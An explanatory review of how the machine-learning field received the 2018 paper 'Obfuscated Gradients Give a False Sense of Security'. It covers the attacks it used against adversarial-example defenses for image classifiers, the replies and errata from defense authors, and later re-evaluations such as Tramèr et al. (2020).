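# How the field received "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018)

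## What the paper found and how ICML honored it

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has changed so slightly that it looks the same to a person, yet a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Researchers have studied this weakness since 2013, and many have proposed defenses, which are meant to keep a classifier accurate on adversarial examples or at least detect them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defenses that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had accepted that year. Seven seemed secure because attackers could not use their gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found ways around this and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. That summer the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave the paper one of its two best paper awards.

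### How an attack works

Researchers can't easily define when a changed image "looks the same" as the original, so they measure the distance between the two. An image x′ counts as adversarial if it is close to the original x and the classifier mislabels it. One common distance, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Another, ℓ2, measures the size of the change over the whole image. The perturbation bound, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may use. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual bound is ε = 0.031 in ℓ∞ with pixel values from 0 to 1, which is about 8 steps on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

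The bound is one part of a threat model, the stated limits on what an attacker knows and may change. All nine defenses were claimed to hold up in the white-box threat model, where the attacker knows the network, its weights and the defense. If the defense makes random choices, the attacker knows how likely each choice is but not which one it will make. Athalye and colleagues tested each defense under the threat model its authors had set. Anyone can fool a classifier by making larger changes than the defense was meant to handle, but that would not have contradicted the claims made for it.

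The standard white-box attack uses the gradient of the model's loss. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is, and the gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, trims the result back inside the bound, and repeats. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many the attack needed to converge.

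Gradient-based attacks fail when the gradient doesn't point in a useful direction, a condition known as gradient masking. Researchers already knew that masking is a poor defense, because the adversarial examples still exist and the attacker has lost only one way of finding them. Some networks learn to produce misleading gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for a different case, in which the design of the defense necessarily causes masking.

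### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defense contains an operation with no useful derivative. Suppose a defense compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Call the compression g and the classifier f, so the defended model computes f(g(x)). The rounding inside g destroys the gradient. But g has to leave an ordinary image nearly unchanged, or the classifier would stop working, so g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of a function that changes nothing is simply 1. The attacker can therefore run the real compression forward and pretend, when computing the gradient, that it was never there:

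∇f(g(x)) at the point x̂ ≈ ∇f(x) at the point g(x̂)

This is the simplest case of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). More generally, BPDA can replace the troublesome layer on the backward pass with any smooth function that behaves roughly like it. Each step is then slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real layer. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement in both directions, the attack failed completely against one defense and became many times weaker against another.

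Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomize the network or the input. A gradient computed from one random draw is of little use for the next, so the attacker uses Expectation over Transformation (EOT), a technique from earlier work by Athalye and others. EOT targets the classifier's average output over all the random transformations. Since the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, the attacker can get a usable direction by averaging the gradients from several draws at each step.

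Vanishing or exploding gradients appear when a defense runs its own optimization loop on the input before classifying it. The unrolled loop amounts to an extremely deep network, and gradients shrink to nothing or blow up as they pass back through its layers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed reparameterization to get around this. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and the defense's loop g leaves its outputs unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then search over z without computing gradients through the loop.

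Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also listed symptoms that should make a researcher suspect masked gradients, while warning that the list may not cover every case. One symptom is a single-step attack that beats an iterative one. Another is random guessing that turns up adversarial examples gradient descent missed. Researchers should also be suspicious if a larger bound doesn't help the attacker, if an attack with no bound ever fails, or if a black-box attacker, who cannot see inside the model, does better than one who can.

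### Thermometer encoding, step by step

That last symptom exposed one of the nine defenses. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted to stop the network from behaving largely linearly, which an earlier theory blamed for adversarial examples. They reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack, up from the previous state of the art of 50.00%.

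Ordinary gradient descent cannot run on rows of ones and zeros, so Buckman and colleagues designed their own attack for the encoded inputs. They also used this attack for adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against that model. The resulting model kept about 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031 when they attacked it the same way.

Their own paper contained a warning sign. They had also tested the defended model on adversarial examples made against a different model, which had adversarial training but no thermometer encoding, and accuracy fell to 67%. Those examples were made without any information from inside the defended model, yet they lowered its accuracy more than the white-box attack, which had full access. The white-box attack was evidently missing adversarial examples that existed.

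Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the 80% figure with the original attack. They then applied BPDA, keeping the real encoding on the forward pass and replacing its hard steps with a smooth ramp on the backward pass. Accuracy dropped to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% at the same bound, so the encoding had made the model easier to attack. They attribute this to training against a weak attack, which never taught the model to resist a strong one. Without adversarial training, the encoding offered no measurable protection, and accuracy fell to 0% at the full bound and 1% at about half of it.

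### Results for all nine defenses

| Defense | Dataset | Bound ε | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Shattered | 0%* |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | Shattered | 0%* |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Stochastic | 0% |
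| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Stochastic | 0%* |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Vanishing or exploding | 9%* |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | None | 15% |

*The defense's authors also proposed combining it with adversarial training. The figure is for the defense alone.

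The datasets differ too much in difficulty for the rows to be read as a ranking. ImageNet, which has large photographs, is much harder than CIFAR-10, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is much easier.

Several defense papers had come close to the attacks that would break them. Xie and colleagues, who resized and padded each image at random, found that their own strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a stronger one, over many more random patterns, as "computationally impossible". EOT does nearly the same thing by sampling, and it reduced accuracy to 0.0%. Song and colleagues, who built PixelDefend, used a generative model to move each image closer to normal images. They set aside attacks through the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required, and BPDA avoided both problems. Dhillon and colleagues, whose stochastic activation pruning switches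 off neurons at random, had tested only a single gradient step computed from one random draw.

Ma and colleagues proposed local intrinsic dimensionality as a way to characterize and detect adversarial examples, and said they did not intend it as a defense. Athalye and colleagues included it anyway because Ma's group had also argued that the detector was hard to evade. Athalye's group evaded it without targeting it, using adversarial examples that the original classifier misclassified with high confidence.

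The attacks only partly broke Defense-GAN, in which Samangouei and colleagues replaced each image with the closest one that a trained image generator could produce. Athalye and colleagues used reparameterization to find adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defense would leave unchanged. The real defense searches imperfectly and often alters such images enough that they no longer fool the classifier. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. The experiments therefore fit the paper's pairing of three problems with three techniques a little loosely. Reparameterization defeated only an idealized defense, and the successes against both real defenses in that class came from BPDA.

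Two defenses showed no obfuscated gradients, and both used adversarial training. The version by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claims made for it. They did note that other researchers had found the method difficult to apply at ImageNet's scale, and that training against ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against other kinds of changes. The claims for the cascade version by Na and colleagues also held up, but they were modest. Its accuracy under attack was about 15% at ε = 0.015, compared with over 70% for the method of Madry and colleagues.

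The study left out three other ICLR papers. Two offered certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof that no attack within the bound can succeed, so looking for a better attack was not the right way to test them. The third claimed security only against black-box attackers. That makes twelve papers in all, although the authors' conference slides give the total as 13 without explaining the difference.

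A single working attack is strong evidence against a defense, since a defender has to show that no attack succeeds. The greater doubt about these numbers is whether the attackers tested faithful versions of the defenses. Only four of the nine had complete source code available at the time, and Athalye and colleagues wrote their own implementations. Stochastic activation pruning was not among the four, and the attack on it later needed a correction. Two years later, Carlini (2020) wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that the vast majority of the defenses had done nothing for robustness and had only made the model hard enough to optimize against that standard attacks usually failed, while slightly modified ones worked.

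### The award

ICML announced its awards on 28 June 2018, according to Synced's *ICML 2018 Announces Best Paper Awards* (2018). *Obfuscated Gradients* is one of two best papers listed on the conference's awards page (ICML, 2018). The other is *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, by Lydia Liu and four colleagues. The three runners-up dealt with the mathematics of games between learning systems, compressing large matrices, and fairness when the designer does not know people's demographic group. The conference had accepted 621 of 2,473 submissions.

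The ICML (2018) conference book says the best paper awards honor "some of the most promising research from the technical program". Winners were also invited to a fast track at the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. ICML gave no award citation for either winner in the book or on the awards page, and its page for the talk by Athalye and colleagues has only the abstract. The committee's reasons for choosing this paper are therefore unknown.

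The best paper award recognized the paper's promise before the conference met, so it is not evidence of the paper's later influence. ICML had a separate test of time award for past impact, which went that year to a 2008 paper that had "retrospectively had a significant impact".

### The plenary talk

The award brought the paper more attention. Every accepted paper at ICML got a talk in one of ten parallel tracks, but the best papers also got half an hour with no other session running. Carlini spoke at 10:00 on 11 July, directly after a keynote on AI and security by Dawn Song of Berkeley.

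Athalye, Carlini and Wagner divided their slides into how they had evaded the defenses and why they had been able to. The first half covered "fixing" gradient descent. Abel (2018), in *ICML 2018 Notes*, recorded the central trick as running the image forward through the real network and backward through a nearly identical one, which is a fair summary of BPDA. Abel's definition of obfuscated gradients, as random and directionless local gradients, is narrower than the paper's.

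The second half of the talk was about method. It began by acknowledging that evaluation took up half the space in most of the papers whose defenses were broken, so carelessness was not the obvious explanation. According to the slides, the problem was a habit from ordinary machine learning, where researchers measure accuracy on a fixed test set and report the number. Security has no such test set, because an attacker adapts to whatever the defender does. The purpose of an evaluation is therefore "to FAIL to show the defense is WRONG". Researchers should try as hard as they can to break their own defense, and believe in it only to the extent that they cannot.

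Researchers defining a threat model must therefore assume that the attacker has read the paper describing the defense. They may limit how far the attacker can change an image, but not which method the attacker uses to find the change. A defense usually doesn't count as progress if it only makes the attacker think harder.

The slides also contain answers to likely objections. One was that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner might not have got their attacks right. They replied that they had reproduced the defenses' original claims under the original weak attacks, shown the defenses' authors the results, and published their code, but acknowledged that "it's possible we didn't" get the attacks right. Another objection was that they had broken the parts of a combined defense only one at a time. They conceded this, but replied that stacking several weak defenses doesn't usually work unless someone can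 argue that each covers the others' weaknesses.

Carlini gave a second talk the next day, in the paper's regular slot, and devoted it entirely to advice on evaluation. In the slides, Athalye and colleagues advise researchers to stop relying only on single-step attacks, to run hundreds or thousands of iterations, and above all to perform an adaptive attack, which they design after fully specifying the defense, using knowledge of how it works. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, explained the point with a toy cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. Someone breaks it by shifting the letters back. The designer switches to 14 places, and the old attack fails, but the new cipher is no more secure. By 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues called adaptive attacks the de facto standard in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

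The plenary closed with a request for "more re-evaluation papers", meaning papers whose main result is a new test of defenses that others have published, since one paper can only do so much in an evaluation. The slides also included advice to learn to break defenses before trying to build one, and suggested two targets: Defense-GAN, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had broken only partly, and the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, which they had not broken at all.

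According to an attendee's blog notes, *[ICML 2018] Day 2* (2018), the request came with a count: other researchers had re-evaluated only 30 of about 200 papers proposing a defense. The 200 fits with Carlini's written advice, which mentions over 200 defense papers on the preprint server arXiv. The 30 comes only from the attendee's notes and does not appear in the text of the slides, so it is best treated as rough. Even if it is off by a factor of two, most published defenses had at that point been attacked only by their own authors.

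## What the authors of the broken defenses said

In their acknowledgements, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner thank six of the defenses' authors for "useful discussion and insights": Bo Li and Xingjun Ma (local intrinsic dimensionality), Laurens van der Maaten (input transformations), Aurko Roy (thermometer encoding), Yang Song (PixelDefend) and Cihang Xie (random resizing and padding). The same six names appear in the first version of the paper, posted on 1 February 2018, so these conversations began before the results were public.

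Those six people worked on five of the seven defenses. Nobody on the list worked on stochastic activation pruning or Defense-GAN, the two defenses whose results later changed, though that may be a coincidence. According to the slides for the ICML talk, Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the defenses' authors, and acknowledgements rarely name everyone who was contacted. Being thanked also doesn't imply agreement, since people who object to a draft get thanked too. Only two footnotes in the published paper report what defense authors said.

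### Two reservations in the footnotes

The first footnote concerns five input transformations that Guo and colleagues tested. Cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of brightness levels, and JPEG compression served as baselines. Of the two new methods, one drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly, and the other, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Guo's group told Athalye and colleagues that the defense might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how the quilting worked.

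The paper's answer is its threat model, in which the attacker knew everything about the defense except the outcomes of its random choices. Guo's group had said their defense was strong because the attacker didn't know those outcomes, and had called this ignorance "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses". An attack that combined EOT with BPDA succeeded without that knowledge, reducing the classifier's accuracy to 0% and making it choose a label picked in advance 100% of the time.

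That refutes the original explanation, but the footnote is about hiding the quilting process itself. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, possibly including the training data, as long as the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. A defender who hid the collection of patches could arguably meet that standard. Their paper doesn't test this case, so the reservation remains unresolved, though it applies only to quilting and not to the other four transformations.

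The second footnote cites personal communication with Ma's group for their point that local intrinsic dimensionality was not meant as a defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reply that Ma's group had still argued it was hard to evade. The reply is convincing, because Ma's group based that argument on a failed attack of their own, and a claim that a method is hard to evade is a security claim whatever its authors call it. Excluding this method changes the headline count only slightly. Six of the remaining eight defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke five of those completely and one partly.

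### The stochastic activation pruning erratum

One defense author got a result corrected. In 2020, Guneet Dhillon, first author on the stochastic activation pruning paper, and Carlini published *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* after finding that the 2018 attack had been run on a weaker version of the defense.

Dhillon and colleagues had drawn the idea for the defense from game theory. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* they treated attacker and model as opponents in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The best strategy in such a game is generally random, so the network should behave randomly too. On each pass it switches off a random subset of its neurons, preferring those with small outputs. (In 2018 Athalye and colleagues described the pruning the wrong way round, as if large outputs were the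 likeliest to go. That may be only a slip of wording, and it is not the flaw in the erratum.)

The original defense averages its predictions over 100 forward passes, each with its own random pruning. The 2018 re-implementation omitted this averaging. A prediction from a single pass is noisy because many neurons are missing, and averaging removes much of that noise.

With the averaging restored, the 2018 attack no longer broke the defense. It got the model to output the attacker's chosen label less than half the time. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0% accuracy in the original results, which counted any wrong label as a success, an easier goal for the attacker.

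Dhillon and Carlini next tried a transfer attack, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples against one model and tries them on another. It succeeded 70% of the time. As with thermometer encoding, an attack that didn't use the defended model's gradients worked better than one that did, so the first attack was missing many adversarial examples. Dhillon and Carlini then found a new way to apply BPDA to the defense, which cut its accuracy to 0.1%.

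A white-box attacker does defeat stochastic activation pruning, so the 2018 verdict still holds, but the original evidence for it was invalid. For two and a half years, the 0% in the results table came from a network that Dhillon's group had not proposed.

The 2018 paper's explanation was also partly wrong. It treated this defense as a case of stochastic gradients, which an attacker could overcome by combining gradients from ten random draws at each step (expectation over transformation, or EOT). That was not enough against the real defense. Athalye and colleagues had noticed at the time that the gradients also blew up because the defense divides by numbers very close to zero. They worked around this but still classified the defense under randomness. A researcher who followed the paper's three categories and used EOT whenever a defense was random would have concluded that this one worked.

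Two checks failed to reveal the error. In the slides, Athalye and colleagues said they had reproduced each defense's original claims against the weak attacks used in its paper. That check was weak evidence here, because Dhillon's group had tested only a single gradient step, and even an incomplete copy of a defense can look strong against such an attack. The paper also included a stricter test, which counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still below 10%. This test guarded against attacks that succeeded by chance, but not against an error in the copy, because the same faulty copy made all ten predictions.

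Carlini took sole responsibility for the mistake, and the erratum includes lessons about re-implementing other people's defenses and about releasing code. A successful attack on a copy of a defense counts against the original only as far as the two match. The safest course is to attack the original code and trained model. If that isn't possible, the attacker can send the adversarial examples to the defense's authors to run through their own system.

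Four of the seven broken defenses had no complete public code when Athalye's group attacked them. For thermometer encoding, the group matched the reported 80% accuracy before breaking the defense, which suggests they had reproduced it correctly. For PixelDefend, they replaced the original image generator with PixelCNN++, a newer variant, because a trained copy was available. The swap is unlikely to explain a fall to 9% accuracy, but it means the defense they tested differed from the one Song's group published.

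### The defenses without a documented reply

There is much less evidence about the other defenses. Web searches found no public reply by Buckman, Xie or Samangouei. The searches did not cover replies by Guo, Ma or Song. They also left out the authors' later papers, the defenses' code repositories, and the threads on OpenReview, the site where ICLR hosts reviews and public comments, so replies may well exist. Even if there were none, that would be weak evidence of what the researchers thought, since people tend to publish nothing about a criticism if they accept it or have moved on to other work.

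Some authors restated their original claims. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) posted a version of *Defense-GAN* in May 2018, three months after the attack became public. In its abstract they still call the defense "consistently effective against different attack methods". They list as an advantage that the defense's search loop makes gradient-based white-box attacks difficult, while Athalye and colleagues considered the same loop a textbook cause of obfuscated gradients.

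One of Samangouei and colleagues' threat models gave the attacker even the random seed, which is more than Athalye's group assumed. Two of their three white-box attacks took only a single gradient step, but the third was an iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner, considered among the strongest at the time. The 2018 evidence cast doubt on the Samangouei group's claim but did not refute it, because Athalye's group had only partly broken the real defense. Other researchers broke it fully later.

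Similarly, Google's research site still carries the abstract of the thermometer encoding paper, in which Buckman and colleagues write that the encoding "significantly increases the robustness of the network to adversarial examples". Sites like this usually keep abstracts as published, so this is not evidence that they were defending the claim against the later attack.

### How the claims changed between versions

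Athalye, Carlini and Wagner revised their claims during 2018, mostly to narrow them. In the abstract of the first version, they said they had examined "all defenses" accepted at ICLR 2018, found that seven of eight relied on obfuscated gradients, and circumvented all seven. "All defenses" was wrong because, as they explained in the body of the same version, they had left out the certified defenses and the one that claimed only black-box security.

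Athalye, Carlini and Wagner revised the abstract to describe the sample as "non-certified white-box-secure defenses" and kept the count at seven of eight with obfuscated gradients. In the final abstract the count is seven of nine, and they broke six of the seven completely and one partly "in the original threat model each paper considers". The ninth defense is the cascade adversarial training of Na and colleagues, which is missing from the first version's reference list. Adding it lowered the share with obfuscated gradients from 88% to 78%.

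The result for Defense-GAN changed more. The first version of the paper gave its accuracy under attack as 0%, and the final version gives 55%. In a note to the final table, Athalye and colleagues still assign 0% to the defense's "fundamental principle", meaning an ideal version that searches perfectly, which is probably what the first figure referred to. The new figure is fairer because the claim under test was about a working system. Yet in the published conclusion they still write that they circumvented seven of nine defenses, without mentioning that one break was partial.

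They also softened some wording. One preprint described Defense-GAN as "not accurate on CIFAR", while the published paper says that Defense-GAN's authors had not argued it was secure on CIFAR. They also removed the preprint's warning to anyone planning to repair a broken defense that blocking one specific attack, for example by adjusting a setting, does not make a defense robust. The published version keeps only the milder advice that a modified defense needs a new adaptive attack.

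Critics may have prompted some of these changes, but no source connects any revision to a complaint from a defense's author. The later acknowledgements thank Aditi Raghunathan for comments on an early draft, and she was first author of one of the certified defenses that the word "all" had wrongly covered. The timing is consistent with her comments having led to the new wording, but no source confirms that they did.

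### Three objections from the talk

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also included answers to objections in the backup slides for their ICML talk. They didn't name anyone who had raised the objections, so these are ones they expected to hear, or perhaps had already heard.

One objection was that obfuscated gradients are just gradient masking, which researchers already knew about. Athalye and colleagues disagreed, arguing that if this were so, seven of nine ICLR defenses would not have relied on them. This argument is weak, because the figure shows that authors and reviewers failed to recognize the problem, which can happen even with a known one. It also fits poorly with the paper's abstract, which calls obfuscated gradients "a kind of gradient masking". A better reply would draw on the paper's distinction between masking that a network learns and masking that follows from the design, since an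 attacker who knows the design can often work around the second kind. On this account, obfuscated gradients are a subtype of gradient masking, and the paper's main contribution is the set of attacks.

The objection that Athalye's group had broken combined defenses only one part at a time is stronger. It applies most directly to Guo and colleagues, who had tried several combinations of transformations. Athalye's group conceded it, and based their reply about stacking weak defenses on a 2017 study that Carlini co-wrote. That study gives good reason to expect the combinations to fail, and to ask their authors for evidence that they don't, but it didn't test these particular combinations. An attack that works on each part separately may not defeat them all at once.

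The last objection was that Athalye and colleagues had not tried each defense together with adversarial training. They answered "Not usually" and added that the combination is sometimes worse than adversarial training alone. The papers for four of the broken defenses had proposed such a combination, and Athalye and colleagues report results for two. Thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse and PixelDefend added nothing to it, which are strong results against the two CIFAR-10 defenses. The objection still holds for the other two, input transformations and random resizing, which were built for ImageNet, because the paper gives no figures for their combined versions.

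## Later studies that attacked newer defenses

The first follow-up, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, appeared the same year. Athalye and Carlini attacked two defenses that had been accepted at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) and claimed to withstand white-box attacks. They reduced the accuracy of both to 0% on ImageNet without changing any pixel by more than 4/255, a tighter limit than either defense paper had used.

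The Pixel Deflection defense swaps randomly chosen pixels for nearby ones and then smooths the image. The swap has no useful derivative, so Athalye and Carlini used BPDA. They made the classifier output a label picked in advance for 97% of images. They counted an image only if the attack on it worked nine times out of ten.

The other defense, by Liao and colleagues, passes each image through a neural network trained to remove adversarial noise. Athalye and Carlini broke it by applying the standard iterative attack, without modification, to the denoiser and classifier together. Nothing in the defense is random or blocks gradients, so it did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

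Liao's group had tested "oblivious" attackers, who don't know that a defense is in place, and their paper acknowledges this. Strictly speaking, the new attack did not contradict their results. Athalye and Carlini replied that security against oblivious attackers isn't useful, because any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be present. Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker in 2017 only to show that some defenses fail even against a very weak opponent. Their argument is a good one about security, but it challenges the relevance of the original numbers, not their accuracy.

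The 2018 attacks left Defense-GAN with 55% accuracy. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), other researchers later cut that to 3% with an attack from their work on a method called the Robust Manifold Defense. All seven of the 2018 defenses with obfuscated gradients had now been broken. Defense-GAN's generator makes images from short lists of numbers called latent codes, and the new attack searches for two codes that produce nearby images with different labels. The researchers also used the attack for adversarial training and built the most robust MNIST classifier known at the time.

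### Thirteen defenses and their adaptive tests

By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defense also tried an adaptive attack on it. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether the defenses had become any stronger as a result. They chose thirteen defenses from papers that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS had recently accepted, and circumvented all of them.

They picked each defense because it clearly illustrated some idea, and when they expected two to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported on every defense they initially selected, so they dropped none for being hard to break. They say that "nearly all" of the thirteen papers included an adaptive test, but by their own descriptions, three contained no explicit one.

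One of the thirteen masked gradients on purpose, two years after the 2018 paper had called masking a flaw. Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual activation function, which determines what each neuron passes on to the next layer, with one they called k-Winners-Take-All. It keeps the k largest outputs in a layer, y, and sets the rest to zero:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

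In the strongest version, k was a tenth of the neurons in the layer. A tiny change to the image changes which neurons are among the k most active, so the network's output jumps and an attacker can't use the gradient to tell how to change the image. Xiao's group reported 13.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and 50.0% when they added adversarial training.

They had run gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. They had also tried transfer attacks from a separately trained copy of the network, which they called the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr's group disagreed, because two networks trained from different starting points can differ greatly internally, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

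Tramèr's group first ran the ordinary attack for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss very close to an unmodified image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. A gradient measures the slope within one stretch, not how the loss changes past the next jump. They therefore used 20,000 random perturbations around the image to estimate the average slope over a wider area, and followed that slope for 100 steps. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the plain network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

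A network of the same architecture keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding, the added defense had made adversarial training less effective.

Not all the breaks were this complete. For seven of the thirteen defenses, Tramèr and colleagues give CIFAR-10 accuracy under both the earlier attacks and their own:

| Defense | Bound ε (ℓ∞) | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy under new attack |
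|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 8/255 | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
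| Asymmetrical adversarial training, integrated | 8/255 | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

"Circumvented" covers results ranging from complete failure to a partial loss of accuracy. Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy under attack, but the underlying network scored 42.5% without it, so the defense had added almost nothing. Tramèr's group wanted to show that a better attack would lower the published figures, not necessarily to 0%.

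### Why the adaptive tests failed

Many defenders had tested their work with an attack that broke an earlier defense, without working out what attack their own defense required. ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from those that remain. Yang's group attacked it with BPDA, a reasonable way around the reconstruction step, but did not use EOT to average over the random deletions. Both techniques were in the 2018 paper. Adding EOT cut accuracy from 35% to 15%.

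Sometimes the defenders had stopped the attack too early. Pang and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks to disagree with one another. Nothing in this defense looked likely to mask gradients, but they ran their main attacks for only ten steps. When Tramèr's group tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Repeating the attack three times per image lowered it to 7%, and a different kind of attack reduced it to 0%.

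Asymmetrical adversarial training was a harder case. Yin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and that label's detector accepts or rejects the image. Tramèr's group thought Yin's group had done everything right and at first expected the defense to withstand attack.

The weakness was in the loss function of Yin's attack. Once the attack had fooled the classifier, it raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. But only the detector for the predicted class matters, so the attack could use its limited changes on a detector that had no effect on the result. Tramèr's group instead chose one wrong class at a time, fooled the classifier into predicting it, and then raised only that detector's score, which reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. They called a loss function "consistent" if a higher value always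 means a stronger attack, and found that the tests of several defenses had failed because they used inconsistent loss functions.

The most general advice from Tramèr's group was to keep attacks simple. Hu and colleagues had tested a detector with a loss made of four separate terms, which is hard to optimize and debug. The group instead made an adversarial example that the classifier labeled with high confidence, then moved it gradually back toward the original image until the detector accepted it. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

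All of these attacks used known tools. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had to invent BPDA in 2018, so defenders before them could fairly say that the right attack did not exist yet. The defenders of 2020 had the tools but used them badly, so Tramèr and colleagues blame the way they evaluated their defenses rather than a lack of attack techniques.

Tramèr's group had firmer evidence than the 2018 paper. They could get source code for every defense, which reduced the risk of a copying error like the one behind the stochastic activation pruning erratum. They also contacted all the authors before publishing. Twelve of the thirteen groups confirmed that the new results were accurate, and the thirteenth did not reply.

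All thirteen defenses failed, but Tramèr's group chose them to illustrate ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for defenses in general. The group left out ordinary variants of adversarial training, the family most likely to hold up, because these rarely need a specially designed attack. They also say that some of the techniques may have merit. ME-Net's classifier, for example, kept about 10% accuracy even without its image processing, although its training had included no adversarial examples. The study does show that the thirteen original evaluations were inadequate, and that including an adaptive attack was not enough to make an evaluation sound.

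### AutoAttack and the defenses that passed it

A standard tool might test defenses better than adaptive attacks that defenders run badly. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released such a tool, AutoAttack, in 2020. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes it as a set of complementary attacks with no parameters to tune, and notes that many models that had seemed reliable did much worse against it.

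Tramèr and colleagues argued that tools like AutoAttack could not replace adaptive attacks, which "cannot be automated". Croce and Hein had tested AutoAttack on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied. It reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All to 19%, while the hand-designed attack reduced it to zero. AutoAttack was also weaker against ME-Net. Five of the thirteen defenses detect adversarial examples, and AutoAttack can't be applied directly to those.

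They also argued more generally that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. To defeat AutoAttack, for instance, a designer could start with a randomized defense that resists its query-based attacks, then add a rounding step that blocks its gradient-based ones. An adaptive attacker would get past both easily.

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's 2024 defense, "Ensemble Everything Everywhere," makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, gets predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which discounts any single overconfident layer. Against AutoAttack, it kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Attacks on it also produced changes that looked like the target class, which researchers had previously seen in robust models.

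Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first planted adversarial examples and found that the original test detected them only 60% of the time. They then built a stronger attack from known techniques. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary attack with 500 steps reduced accuracy from 62% to 54%. They lowered it to 33% by making the adversarial examples against a copy of the defense that used a plain average instead of CrossMax. Adding EOT lowered it to 28%, and further tuning to 11%. On CIFAR-100, the final accuracy was 14%. They tested only 100 images, but they repeated each test ten times, and the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

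Their first version had a bug because the attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the bound from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The total change could therefore be ten times what the defense allowed. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results. They now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program. After the stochastic activation pruning erratum, this was the second time someone whose defense had been broken helped correct the attack on it.

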